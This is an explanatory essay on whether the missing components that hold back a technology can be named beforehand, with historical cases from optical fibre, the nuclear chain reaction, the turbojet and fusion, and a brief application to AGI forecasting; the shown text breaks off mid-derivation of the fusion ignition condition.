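# Can missing enabling components be identified before they arrive?

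## What does it mean to identify a missing component in advance?

An enabling component is a part, material, method or resource that a technology needs to do its intended job. Some technologies have waited many years for one. Engineers could sketch a telephone line that carried light before anyone had glass clear enough to make it work, and physicists can describe a fusion power station today although no machine yet confines the hot fuel well enough to run one. Historians can usually identify which component held a technology up. It is much less clear whether the people involved could have identified it at the time, or known how good it had to be and when they would get it.

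The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1969) noted in *The Direction of Technological Change* that the benefit of a good amplifier is lost on a poor loudspeaker. In an invented example, a village committee wants to hold dances in a hall that takes about 1 watt of sound to fill with music. Its amplifier delivers 20 watts, but a loudspeaker turns only a small part of the electrical power it receives into sound and the rest into heat. The committee therefore needs a loudspeaker that converts at least 1/20, or 5 per cent. This is the threshold, the level of performance a component must reach before the whole technology works. If the best loudspeaker measured so far converts 1 per cent, then the performance gap, the ratio of the threshold to the best measured level, is 5. The physical limit, the best performance that the laws of nature allow whatever the engineering, is 100 per cent, because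 no loudspeaker can give out more power as sound than it takes in as electricity. The loudspeaker the committee needs is therefore hard to get, but well within the physical limit.

Suppose somebody builds the 5 per cent loudspeaker. Music fills the hall, but so does the rumble of the record player's motor, which had been too faint to notice, so nobody can dance. The committee had correctly identified a missing component and its threshold, but was wrong to expect a dance. It had missed the question of sufficiency, which is whether the named component is the last one missing, so that the technology works once it arrives.

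The 5 per cent threshold also depends on the amplifier. With a 100-watt amplifier it falls to 1 per cent, and the loudspeaker in the shop is good enough. With a half-watt amplifier it rises to 200 per cent, which is physically impossible, so no improvement to the loudspeaker would help. Anyone who states a threshold for one component is therefore assuming a design for everything around it, usually without saying so.

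### Five questions in one

"Can people identify the missing component?" therefore covers at least five questions:

1. What is missing?
2. How good must it be?
3. Does nature permit it?
4. When will it arrive?
5. Is anything else missing?

People can be right about some of these and wrong about others. In Rosenberg's account, James Watt's steam engine needed a piston that fit the cylinder closely all round, which had hardly mattered in Thomas Newcomen's older engine. Watt had no machine that could bore an accurate cylinder, so he made his first one of tin hammered against a block of hardwood and sealed the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags. He knew what he lacked and roughly how accurate it had to be, and nobody had reason to think it was physically impossible, but he did not know when he would get it. The search lasted until John Wilkinson produced a boring mill, which he had devised for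 cannon. Rosenberg dates the steam engine's commercial practicability from the use of that mill. The accurate cylinder turned out to be nearly the last thing missing, though Watt could hardly have been sure of that beforehand.

Sixteenth-century armourers could state their problem as clearly as Watt could state his, but they had less luck in solving it. They needed plate that would stop a bullet and that a man could still wear. The suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces, and by the middle of the next century infantry commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. Wearable protection against bullets returned only in the twentieth century, with fibres and ceramics that no armourer in 1588 could have named. A missing component can be identified by its function (light armour that stops bullets) or by the means that will supply it (a particular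 fibre). The function is often obvious to everyone in the trade, while the means may depend on a science that does not exist yet, so a claim to have identified the missing component is much weaker if it covers only the function.

Sufficiency is hard to establish for a different reason, because it means showing that nothing else stands in the way. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates showed a new alloy, high-speed steel, at the Paris Exposition. Cutting tools made of it took heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet per minute, where the previous maximum had been 18 to 22. Factories could not just fit the new tools and work four or five times as fast, because their lathes could not stand the strain or drive the other parts quickly enough. Over the following decade makers redesigned the lathe's frame, transmission and controls. As with the record player's motor, few of these parts had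 seemed deficient while the cutting edge limited the machine's speed.

When a missing component will arrive depends least on physics and most on people, money and luck. Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, treats it as generally accepted that technological change is highly uncertain, and he finds it hardly surprising that innovating firms have historically had high failure rates. Signs such as a shrinking performance gap may suggest that a component is near, but they are weaker evidence than a calculation of what the component must do.

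### Why this matters for AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend on these five questions, even when forecasters do not put them that way. Someone who extends the recent trend assumes that nothing essential is missing, or that whatever is missing will come by the same means that produced the trend. Someone who replies that AI lacks a particular ability is naming a missing component, usually by its function, but this helps little in predicting dates unless they also say how much of the ability AGI needs and how far the best systems fall short of that. Disputes over the definition of AGI are largely disputes over the threshold. The human brain is an existence proof, a case in a laboratory or in nature which shows that the required performance is possible, but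 it does not show that present methods can achieve it. Even a complete and correct list of today's gaps may leave out a problem that can be detected only once those gaps are filled, like the village committee's fault, which nobody could hear until the loudspeaker worked.

Most of the systems in these debates rest on language models, programs that produce text piece by piece, each time computing which piece is likely to come next. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training, first on an enormous body of text and then on examples and tasks that reward good answers. After training, the weights stay largely fixed, and conversations with users do not change them. For each task, the model works from its weights and its context, a limited amount of text and other material supplied at the time. Developers can partly work around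 these limits by training new versions and by adding software that saves notes and puts them back into a later context. But a model with fixed weights lacks continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skill from new experience after training.

### How historians describe the lagging part

Historians of technology have three terms for a shortfall that directs people's work, and the terms differ in how early the shortfall becomes apparent. The most widely used is Thomas Hughes's "reverse salient", from *Networks of Power* (1983), his study of electrification. In military usage, a reverse salient is a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind. In a technical system, it is the part that lags and holds back the rest, and it can be an organisation as well as a machine. Every system has a bottleneck that limits its output, but the bottleneck is a reverse salient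 only if the output isn't good enough and somebody needs it corrected.

Hughes's main case was Thomas Edison's direct-current lighting, where the cost of copper wire was a worry from the beginning. A lamp that uses power *P* at voltage *V* draws a current *P*/*V*, and wires of resistance *r* then waste *P*²*r*/*V*² as heat. Doubling the voltage cuts the waste to a quarter, or allows a quarter of the copper for the same waste. But a lamp's power is also *V*²/*R*, where *R* is the resistance of its filament, so at double the voltage a lamp of the same power needs a filament with four times the resistance. Edison could therefore work out from the price of copper that he needed a high-resistance filament before he had one. The engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, in *The Technical Shaping of Technology*, uses the same lighting system to show how far constraints of this kind can narrow engineers'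 choices.

Edison's filament is an encouraging case for naming components in advance, but the later history of the same system is less so. Edison knew that low-voltage direct current was too expensive to send far. He introduced a three-wire circuit to save copper, and tried storage batteries and different arrangements of generators, but these didn't help enough. The solution was alternating current, which meant a different system. Edison had correctly identified the lagging part, but he looked for the solution among improvements to the system he already had.

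Rosenberg's own term is "focusing device", meaning something that directs inventors to a particular problem. He argued that a firm gains from any reduction in cost, so the wish to cut costs cannot explain why inventors work on one problem rather than another. His explanation was that complex machinery produces imbalances that are hard to ignore. John Kay's flying shuttle sped up weaving until spinners could not keep pace, and new spinning machines then created a shortage of weaving capacity, which led to Edmund Cartwright's power loom. Strikes and wars also directed inventors to particular problems. Richard Roberts built his self-acting spinning mule in 1825 because Manchester manufacturers whose spinners were on strike asked him for help.

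This explains a good deal about where people look, but less about what they will find. Rosenberg writes that his focusing devices drew attention to problems whose solutions "were within the capacity of society at the time", but people learn that by solving the problems. His cases are nearly all successes, with the armourers mentioned only in a footnote, and he concedes early in the article that historical examples prove nothing by themselves.

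Both of these terms mostly describe shortfalls that people have already run into. In *The origins of the turbojet revolution*, the historian Edward Constant (1980) coined the term "presumptive anomaly" for a shortfall that people have not yet run into. The existing technology still works, and may still be improving, but scientific theory implies that it will fail under some future condition, or that a quite different system would do much better. Constant's example was the aircraft propeller, which loses efficiency as its blade tips approach the speed of sound. In the 1930s, a few designers concluded that aircraft would soon be fast enough for this to matter, and they began work on the jet engine while propeller aircraft were still setting records.

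Theory can warn a field early that a component is missing, but it can also send the field after the wrong one. *Air Reactions to Objects Moving at Rates Above the Velocity of Sound*, an early report on propellers, describes a "tradition general among aeronautical engineers" that the speed of sound set a physical limit on tip speeds. The tradition rested on an analogy with cavitation, which affects ships' propellers that turn too fast. The report reexamines the physics of propellers and projectiles, so its author evidently considered the question open. A limit that everybody expects may rest on sound theory or on an unchecked comparison, and people in the profession can find it hard to tell which. In other cases the theory itself misleads. *eng qua eng*, a collection of extracts from writing about engineering, includes a passage on aircraft stability that describes how concern with one slow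 oscillation that stood out in the mathematics "blinded" aeronautical engineers for a quarter of a century to what mattered in flight.

### A standard for saying that one thing gated another

None of the three terms includes a standard of evidence for claiming that a technology could not have existed without a given component. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of invention, proposes a test in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, an essay on his blog, The Roots of Progress. The test requires a strong motive to build the thing, several earlier attempts, a measurable shortfall in some dimension that matters in practice, and a new component that made a large difference in that dimension. His model case is the computer. Armies and businesses wanted fast calculation, but the working machines built to provide it, such as the Harvard Mark I, which computed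 with electromechanical relays, were too slow to be of much use. ENIAC, completed in 1945, used vacuum tubes and was about 600 times faster than the Mark I at division and over 2,000 times faster at multiplication. Crawford concludes that the computer could not have existed before the vacuum-tube amplifier of 1907.

Even this strong case leaves the sufficiency question unresolved, decades after the event and with all the records available. ENIAC had more than 17,000 tubes, and its engineers worried that they would fail too often, so the computer may also have had to wait for more reliable ones. Crawford thinks this is plausible but cannot settle it, because he knows of no failed attempt to build a fully electronic computer from worse tubes. He allows that after 1907 the only thing missing may have been an insight.

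The companion essay, The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, lists what else may be missing: scientific foundations, components, materials, manufacturing techniques, and a market at a price people will pay. Crawford had long wondered why navies did not signal with flags until the late 1700s, since flags are simple and the need was plain. Then he read an essay by the historian Anton Howes and saw that sailors needed telescopes on board to make out a distant flag. If a careful student of invention can overlook the telescope two centuries later, a person at the time could have overlooked it too. Crawford ends the essay unable to think of a gap that his model leaves unexplained, and one reader commented that such a model is hard to falsify. That objection is fair, and it matters more when the model is used for prediction.

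Crawford built his test to judge the past, and a forecaster can use only three of its four parts. Motive, failed attempts and a measured shortfall can all be on record before the component exists. Together they are good evidence that something is missing and of how far short the present versions fall. Only the arrival of the new component shows that it was the right one, which is too late for a forecast. The test also doesn't imply that anyone saw the component coming. The people who developed the vacuum tube, for example, wanted it for radio and telephony. Crawford also finds it unsurprising when a commercial product follows a key component by a decade or more, or by two to three decades if the enabler is a scientific discovery.

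A forecaster has to substitute something for that fourth part, such as a calculation of the threshold from the rest of the design, as with Edison's filament, an argument from physics that the threshold lies within the limit, or a laboratory sample that already comes close. In 1966, engineers working on optical fibre had the first two but no such sample.

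## How did engineers know in 1966 what optical fibre lacked?

In July 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham, two engineers at Standard Telecommunication Laboratories (STL) in Harlow, England, published *Dielectric-fibre surface waveguides for optical frequencies*. They proposed to carry telephone calls as light inside a thin glass fibre, and concluded that the scheme depended mainly on clearer glass, with a loss of no more than about 20 decibels per kilometre.

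If light enters a fibre with power *P*₁ and leaves with power *P*₂, the loss in decibels (dB) is 10 × log₁₀(*P*₁/*P*₂). A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the light and a loss of 20 dB leaves a hundredth, so at 20 dB/km 1 per cent of the light survives one kilometre. According to Optical Fibre History's *How the fibre communications revolution began*, STL told the press in January 1966 that the best readily available material lost about 1,000 dB/km, or 1 dB per metre. A loss of 3 dB leaves almost exactly half the light, so light in that glass halves about every three metres. After a kilometre the surviving fraction is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and no laser could get a single photon (a particle of light) to the far end.

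Meeting the target meant cutting the loss in glass from 1,000 to 20 dB/km. Absorption in decibels is proportional to the amount of absorbing impurity in the glass, so if impurities cause nearly all the loss, glassmakers had to remove 98 per cent of them, which is a performance gap of 50. Kao (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Sand from Centuries Past*, gives 200 dB/km for the most transparent glass of the time, which reduces the gap to 10. In *Through a Glass Brightly*, Donald Keck, one of the physicists who later made the first fibre to meet the target, puts the necessary improvement at a factor of 10⁹⁸. His figure is correct, but it makes the task look hopeless because it compares the light that survives one kilometre in the two glasses, not the amounts of impurity.

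### Why glass became the obstacle

The first lasers, in 1960, raised the prospect of roughly 100,000 times the capacity of a microwave link, but engineers had no good way to transmit the light. At STL, a laser beam sent through open air wandered by several times its own width. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, tried refocusing the beam with a lens every 100 metres. When STL repeated the experiment, the beam drifted out of the lenses even on still nights. Charles Eaglesfield of STL calculated that a one-inch pipe with a silvered lining would lose only 1.6 dB/km, but according to Hecht, in *The Remarkable Fiber Optic Vision Of Charles Kao*, real pipes lost more than 125 dB/km.

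One of the rejected designs would have made clearer glass unnecessary. Antoni Karbowiak, who led Kao's group, proposed a film so thin that about 99 per cent of the light would travel in the air beside it. Material with a loss of 1,000 dB/km would then have performed like material with a loss of 10 dB/km. But when Kao and Hockham laid such a ribbon over a curved support, red light escaped from it all over the laboratory.

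A bare glass thread would keep most of the light in the surrounding air, but to carry light along a single path it would have to be less than 0.2 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) thick, too thin to handle. Wrapping it in a second glass with a refractive index about 1 per cent lower allowed a practical core of about 4 microns. The light then travelled inside the glass, so the clarity of the glass determined how far it could go. Kao and Hockham could therefore identify the missing component, clear enough glass, only once they had settled on a design. Karbowiak, who left for a professorship in Australia, did not share their confidence in the design and warned Kao that he was off on "a wild goose chase".

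### Where the 20 decibels came from

Kao and Hockham wanted fibre for cables that would each carry hundreds of calls between telephone exchanges about 10 km apart. Hecht writes that this use required a loss of no more than 20 dB/km. At that loss, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Charles Kao Beat Bell Labs to the Fiber-Optic Revolution* (2016), a signal could travel several kilometres before it needed amplifying.

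A rough calculation from figures that STL gave the press shows why the requirement falls in that region. The fibre could carry 10 milliwatts of light and a bandwidth of 1 gigahertz. At a wavelength of 0.6 microns, 10 milliwatts is about 3 × 10¹⁶ photons per second, or 30 million for each of a billion pulses. Even a perfect detector needs about 20 photons to register a pulse reliably, so the light can weaken by a factor of about a million, or 60 dB, before it needs an amplifier. In glass with a loss of 1,000 dB/km, the light weakens that much in 60 metres, so a 10 km route needs more than 160 amplifiers. At 20 dB/km it takes 3 km, and three amplifiers are enough. There was no sharp threshold, because real lasers and detectors would have done worse and a telephone company willing to house more amplifiers could have accepted 40 dB/km. But the calculation does not depend on what glass could do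 in 1966.

In the passages of the 1966 paper that Kao quotes in his lecture, he and Hockham call a loss of about 20 dB/km "required", and they also call it "foreseeable" once glassmakers cut the iron in the glass to one part per million. *Thulium- and Holmium-Doped Silica Fibres for 2 μm High-Power and Highly-Efficient Lasers* (2026), an article on fibre lasers, presents it only as the loss that Kao and Hockham showed to be achievable. Kao could have chosen the requirement to suit the loss he expected to get, but in Hecht's account he set the requirement first and then asked a glass specialist whether it was possible. That account draws partly on interviews from the 1990s. A better reason to accept 20 dB/km as a real threshold is that the needs of the link lead to a similar figure without any information about glass.

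### Two questions about the same material

Bell Labs had considered glass fibre too. Ivan Kaminow, then a young scientist there, suggested it to his boss, Rudolf Kompfner, who asked how transparent the best available glass was. The clearest glass Kaminow could find in the *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics* was silica, with a loss of about 1 dB per metre, and Kompfner told him to forget it.

Kao asked what causes the loss and whether the causes could be removed. In an unpublished memoir that Hecht quotes, he remarks that apparently nobody had asked this before. There had been no reason to, because the longest fibres in use were bundles a few metres long for looking inside the body, and glass that lost 1 dB per metre was good enough for them. Europhysics News (1985) likewise describes the fibres of the time as short-distance light guides. The handbook figure was poor evidence of how clear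 glass could become, because it reflected how clear people had needed glass to be. The best measured level is good evidence of a limit only when people have been trying hard to improve it.

Light weakens as it travels through glass because the glass itself absorbs some wavelengths, impurities absorb others, and small irregularities in the structure scatter light out of its path. Scattering mattered most for the physical limit, because the irregularities are frozen in when the glass cools and purification cannot remove them. Eaglesfield consulted Aniuta Winter, a French authority on glass, who estimated scattering in quartz at less than 5 dB/km. Robert Maurer, a physicist at the American firm Corning Glass Works, had published measurements in 1956 that implied about 1 dB/km at a wavelength of 1 micron, and Kao cited his paper.

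Scattering of this kind grows as the fourth power of the frequency, so 1 dB/km at 1 micron means nearly 8 dB/km at 0.6 microns, the wavelength of Kao and Hockham's forecast. That is below 20 dB/km by a factor of about 2.5, much less than the factor of 20 between the headline figures. The same rule gives 0.17 dB/km at 1.55 microns, which is the loss of mass-produced fibre today.

That left the impurities. Harold Rawson, a professor of glass technology at the University of Sheffield, told Kao that they caused the absorption and that purification should bring it below 20 dB/km. He had evidence from his student Fiona Steele's work on iron, the strongest absorber and the source of the green tint in bottle glass. His answer was still an expert's judgment, because nobody had made such glass, and Kao wondered whether anyone could reduce iron, copper and manganese to parts per million or even parts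 per billion.

Hockham meanwhile looked for a second obstacle. The first fibres lost so much light that nobody could tell whether bends or small errors in diameter would also ruin the signal. According to Optical Fibre History, he therefore built enlarged metal models with deliberate variations in diameter and sent microwaves, whose wavelength is longer in the same proportion, through them. The losses were encouragingly low, and calculation showed that bends wider than about a millimetre would hardly matter. This was the closest anyone in 1966 came to testing whether clearer glass would be sufficient, and it covered only the faults Hockham had thought of.

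### The doubters and the 1969 measurement

Kao spent the next few years travelling to persuade others. The British Post Office, which ran the telephones, and the Ministry of Defence started research programmes, although people at the Post Office had earlier been "somewhat scathing". Bell Labs mattered most to him, and its officials told him that solids were not transparent enough.

The sceptics had grounds for doubt, since every published figure for glass supported them. Keck recalls that the best instruments could detect impurities only down to parts per million, when the work needed parts per billion, so a glassmaker could not check the purity required. But self-interest also played a part. According to Optical Fibre History, many laboratories had staked their programmes and reputations on a rival, the long-distance microwave waveguide, a buried metal pipe about two inches across. Bell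 Labs led that work, and AT&T's regulated profits and America's open spaces made the pipes affordable. STL's managers had already dropped their own waveguide project as unprofitable in crowded Britain, so they had less to lose by listening to Kao.

Kao decided that measuring the loss in glass would do more than arguing further. Samples of the purest glass were only about 20 cm long, and a block of that length with a loss of 20 dB/km removes about 0.1 per cent of the light. Effects at the polished surfaces could easily be ten times as large, and a trace of dirt could absorb as much light as the glass. According to Kao, spectrophotometers, the instruments that measure absorption, could then resolve about 43 dB/km. His group built one that reached 21.7 dB/km, then a two-beam version that reached 4.3. He and his colleague M. W. Jones at first seemed to find no loss in fused silica, which is nearly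 pure silicon dioxide. They knew sceptics would not believe this, so they rechecked everything for months before publishing in April 1969. Their best samples lost about 5 dB/km at a wavelength near 0.85 microns.

The reading of 5 was imprecise, because the instrument could resolve only 4.3, but the loss could have been twice as high and still have met the target comfortably. Laboratories now had proof that a material could meet the target. Dave Pearson, who ran a small fibre project at Bell Labs, said that "Kao gave everybody a jolt", and Bell added several people to his group.

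### Corning's route

Corning, the company that would solve the problem, had also been asked for a fibre with a loss below 20 dB/km. William Shaver of Corning brought the request home from Britain on 17 June 1966. Keck says that it came from the military. Hecht's *The Breakthrough Birth of Low-Loss Fiber Optics* names the Post Office, as does *The world's first low-loss optical fiber for telecommunications*, a nomination for an engineering award on ETHW. The nomination also traces the specification to Kao's paper. The paper was still a month from publication, but Kao had presented its substance in London in January. Corning gave the job to Maurer, whose scattering measurements Kao had cited, and Maurer recalls that "there was no great urgency."

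Most groups, including those at Bell Labs and the Post Office, set out to purify compound glasses, which mix silica with other oxides. These were the obvious choice because they melt at convenient temperatures and come in many refractive indices, so it is easy to find one for the core and another for the cladding around it. Fused silica starts out far purer but softens only at about 1,650 °C. Its refractive index is also lower than that of almost any other glass, so the core needs an additive to raise its index, and additives tend to increase the loss.

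Maurer chose silica anyway. "I had no reason to think it was any better," he said later, "but nobody else was working on it." He expected to learn something new even if he failed. In the 1930s Corning's chemist Franklin Hyde had found a way to make silica by burning a vapour, which left the impurities behind, and the company later used such silica in mirrors and missile nose cones. Its research centre also had one furnace hot enough to soften silica, left over from a semiconductor project. So Corning had glass of about the right purity before Kao asked for it, but had never studied its transparency closely.

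The first fibres lost far too much light. Maurer's team had put a rod of silica containing titanium inside a tube of pure silica and drawn the two out together. About half of the loss came from the titanium, which lost oxygen in the heat and began to absorb light. The other half came from defects where the core met the cladding, a source of loss that Keck writes no publication mentioned at the time. Kao's measurement could not have revealed it, because he measured a solid block, which has no such boundary. The team replaced the rod with a thin layer of glass soot on the inside of the tube, using a laboratory vacuum cleaner to draw the soot through.

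On 7 August 1970 Keck measured a loss of 17 dB/km in a 29-metre piece of fibre. Two weeks later a 210-metre piece gave 16.9, and the Post Office's laboratory later measured 15. *Applied Physics Letters* at first rejected the team's paper. The reviewer found it "rather difficult to visualize" a glass whose scattering alone was below 20 dB/km, although Maurer's much lower figure had been in print for 14 years.

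The 1970 fibre met the 1966 target for clarity, but heating it to undo the damage to the titanium had left it too brittle to use. The target did not cover strength. In June 1972 Corning drew a fibre with germanium instead of titanium in the core. It lost 4 dB/km, needed no heat treatment and did not break easily.

### The light source

Clear fibre needed a suitable light source. In the first half of the 1960s, Kao was already pressing STL's laser group for a semiconductor laser, a tiny diode that emits light when current passes through it. The laser had to emit in the near infrared, suit the fibre's narrow core, last a long time and run at room temperature without liquid nitrogen. The 1969 measurement strengthened the case for it by showing that silica was clearest close to the wavelength that gallium arsenide lasers emit.

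In 1966 no semiconductor laser could run continuously at room temperature for more than a few seconds. In 1970, a few months before Maurer announced his fibre, Zhores Alferov's group in Leningrad demonstrated the first that could. Bell Labs then spent years developing diodes that would last a million hours. Kao had correctly named the laser as a second missing component, and it came from a laboratory that neither he nor Corning directed. He might have managed without it for a while, since Bell Labs decided in the early 1970s that light-emitting diodes, which are simpler than lasers, would do for 10 km links if the fibre had a wider core.

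### The five questions in 1966 and 1969

| Question | July 1966 | April 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing? | Purer glass, and a diode laser that runs at room temperature | A fibre as clear as the best silica block, and the same laser |
| How good must it be? | About 20 dB/km for links between exchanges | The same |
| Does nature permit it? | Probably: scattering is low enough, and experts expect purification to work | Yes, in a block: about 5 dB/km |
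| When will it arrive? | Nobody knows | Nobody knows |
| Is anything else missing? | Bends and uneven diameter look harmless | Losses at the core's boundary, which no publication mentions, and a fibre that does not break |

The 1969 measurement changed the third answer most and the fourth hardly at all. An outsider who trusted it would still have looked for progress among the groups purifying compound glasses, because most groups were doing that. Corning was then 16 months from success and kept its method secret. It knew just as little about its rivals' work. Maurer expected them to report similar results in London in September 1970 and was surprised that they had so little.

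Most of the audience at that meeting still expected microwave waveguides to be the next generation of long-distance lines. Richard Dyott, a Post Office engineer, told them to lay the pipes, and he and his colleagues would later fill them with fibre. Bell Labs wound down its waveguide research in 1975. According to Optical Fibre History, STL and its parent company installed a 9 km fibre link between the exchanges at Hitchin and Stevenage in 1977, almost exactly the job Kao and Hockham had described 11 years earlier. The link used the wider-cored fibre that Bell Labs favoured, but within a few years telephone companies were going back to the narrow core Kao had recommended.

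## Why were other named thresholds reached much later, or without result?

Clear fibre arrived four years after Kao and Hockham named it. The five components in this section took longer. The shortest wait was about five years, and one component, a plasma fit for a fusion power station, was named in 1955 and still hasn't been achieved. In each case somebody stated the requirement well before anyone met it, and usually got it about right.

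### The nuclear chain reaction

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction while crossing a London street in September 1933, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they can enter nuclei easily without being repelled. Szilard reasoned that if some element gave off more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, each reaction would set off more than one other. If each reaction released two neutrons, about 80 rounds of doubling would reach every atom in a kilogram of a heavy metal.

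The threshold was therefore one neutron released for each one absorbed, plus enough to replace those that escape through the surface. Szilard saw that a thicker piece loses a smaller share of its neutrons. He wrote in a July 1934 patent amendment, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that above a critical thickness "I can produce an explosion."

Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, or whether any would. He suspected beryllium, whose nucleus has four protons and five neutrons. A colleague, interviewed for Web of Stories, recalled that physicists did not yet know atomic masses accurately, and that the fifth neutron seemed to Szilard to be unbound. Removing that neutron takes 1.67 million electronvolts, so the reaction he hoped for uses up energy. Szilard claimed that his 1934 experiment, which knocked neutrons out of beryllium with X-rays, led Hans Bethe to correct the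 accepted mass of helium and so explain why beryllium is stable. He also bombarded indium with neutrons and discovered a new kind of radioactivity, but not the reaction he needed.

Szilard's patent application, first filed on 12 March 1934 according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, shows how little evidence he had. One of its schemes alternated carbon and beryllium and relied on bound pairs of neutrons, which nobody had observed. A passage he later cut named uranium and thorium as elements unstable enough to release energy by breaking up. He found little support for a large research project, and the people who turned him down had a fair case, because he had no evidence that the element he needed existed, whereas Kao could cite measurements suggesting that clear glass was possible.

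Evidence that uranium could be split went unrecognised for four years. In Rome in 1934, Enrico Fermi's group bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split some of it, but they mistook the products for new, heavier elements. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin who were also studying those supposed elements, identified barium among the products in December 1938. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then explained that the uranium nucleus had split.

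In July 1939, *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium* (Anderson, Fermi and Szilard, 1939) concluded that a chain reaction was possible if something could slow the neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite could do this, but commercial graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The Nuclear Museum counts the discovery and removal of that boron among the steps that led to the first self-sustaining reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. That was four years after Szilard found a suitable element, which he had already waited five years for.

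### The turbojet

Whittle's jet engine was a gas turbine, in which a compressor squeezes air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas turns a turbine that drives the compressor. In a jet, the remaining energy pushes the gas out of the back. The gas turbine was an old idea with a poor record. MIT's *Early Gas Turbine History* lists a British patent of 1791, a Berlin project that failed in 1904 and a French machine of 1906 that produced no useful power.

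The gas turbine was difficult to make work because its compressor uses a large share of the turbine's output. In an ideal engine that share is *T*₁*r*⁰·²⁸⁶/*T*₃, where *T*₁ is the temperature of the incoming air in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), *T*₃ is the temperature of the gas entering the turbine, and *r* is the factor by which the compressor raises the pressure. A real engine produces just enough power to run itself when the product of the compressor and turbine efficiencies equals this share. With air at 288 K, gas at 1,050 K and a pressure ratio of 4, the share is 0.41. If the compressor and turbine are each 65 per cent efficient, the product is 0.42 and the engine barely keeps itself turning. At 80 per cent the product is 0.64, which leaves more than a third of the turbine's output for useful work.

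Official studies in Britain and the United States judged the prospects poor. W. J. Stern reported to the British Air Ministry in 1920 that gas turbines would be too heavy and use too much fuel for aircraft. According to one of IMechE's *Readers letters*, the Aeronautical Research Committee considered the subject "very fully" that year and recommended no action.

The calculation in the American study was sound. *Jet Propulsion for Airplanes*, which Buckingham finished at the US Bureau of Standards in March 1922, analysed a jet without a turbine. A piston engine drove the compressor, and the burning mixture left the nozzle at about a mile per second. An aircraft flying at speed *u* with a jet of speed *v* turns a fraction 2*u*/(*u* + *v*) of the jet's mechanical energy into useful work. At 250 mph, the highest speed then expected, that is about 13 per cent, compared with the 70 per cent Buckingham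 assumed for a propeller. The jet used the heat in its fuel more efficiently, which narrowed the difference, but he still found that it would need about four times as much fuel as an engine driving a propeller. He saw no prospect that such a scheme would "ever be of practical value, even for military purposes".

He was generous about components, assuming a compressor efficiency of 85 per cent, which was more than Whittle would later hope for. The flying speed and the mixture decided his result. He assumed that a propeller would stay 70 per cent efficient at any speed, which left out the loss at high tip speeds that later turned designers towards the jet. He also assumed air at sea-level pressure and fixed the mixture at 15 pounds of air to one of fuel, arguing that extra air would reduce efficiency more than slowing the jet would improve it. His tables imply that a jet would burn about five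 times as much fuel as a propeller engine at 200 mph and about three times as much at 350 mph, but no aircraft then flew that fast.

Two British engineers changed these assumptions. In 1926 Alan Griffith of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory, proposed designing compressor and turbine blades as small wings, which could make them more efficient. He intended the engine to drive a propeller. In 1928 Frank Whittle, then an RAF cadet, wrote a thesis on the future of aircraft. The engineer G. B. R. Feilden records that Whittle was thinking of flying at 500 mph at heights where the thin air offers little resistance.

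Whittle (1945), in *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine*, complained of a "curious tendency to take it for granted" that compressors and turbines had to be inefficient. He also listed how height and speed would help the engine. Cold air reduces the compressor's share, and at 220 K the figure of 0.41 falls to 0.31. The aircraft's forward motion does part of the compression. In a jet, the turbine only has to drive the compressor, so its losses affect only part of the expansion.

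His first design also used far more air than Buckingham's. It burned 0.3635 pounds of fuel in 26 pounds of air each second, about 1 part fuel to 70 parts air, to give a static thrust of 1,240 pounds. Those figures imply a jet speed of about 1,000 mph. At his target speed of 600 mph, an aircraft would turn about three-quarters of the jet's energy into useful work.

Whittle applied for a patent in January 1930. The Air Ministry turned the idea down, manufacturers were not interested, and he let the patent lapse. Investment bankers backed a company, Power Jets, in March 1936, with an initial £2,000. Whittle wanted a single-stage compressor with a pressure ratio of 4 and an efficiency of 80 per cent. As far as he knew, nobody had exceeded a ratio of 2½, and the general view was that he would be lucky to get an efficiency of 65 per cent.

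Power Jets ordered the engine in June 1936, and it ran on 12 April 1937. It started at the first attempt and then raced out of control. The compressor performed far below its design and combustion was poor, but the engine did drive itself. Hans von Ohain's engine, developed independently in Germany, powered the first jet aircraft in August 1939, and Whittle's flew in May 1941. Kings Norton recalls in *A Wrack Behind* that Whittle's success persuaded the RAE's team, who had been working on a propeller engine, to switch to jets.

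The Americans were slower, and Buckingham's arithmetic was only part of the reason. In the history thesis *Missed Opportunities*, Negrel (1989) blames the strategy and committee structure of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had published Buckingham's report. The committee aimed to get the most out of existing technology, which meant propeller aircraft, so it had little reason to recalculate the jet for speeds that propellers could not reach.

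### Fusion

Fusion power stations would join nuclei of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be at 100 million degrees or more. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from its atoms. In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, worked out how well a reactor must hold its heat.

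Let *n* be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre and *T* the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), where 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees. The confinement time *τ* measures how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. A cubic metre of plasma holds heat of 3*nT* and loses it at a rate of 3*nT*/*τ*. Its nuclei fuse at a rate of *n*²⟨*σv*⟩/4, where ⟨*σv*⟩ describes how readily they fuse at that temperature. Each reaction leaves an energy *ε* of 3,500 keV in the plasma, and a neutron carries the rest away. Fusion keeps the plasma hot without outside heating, a condition called ignition, when

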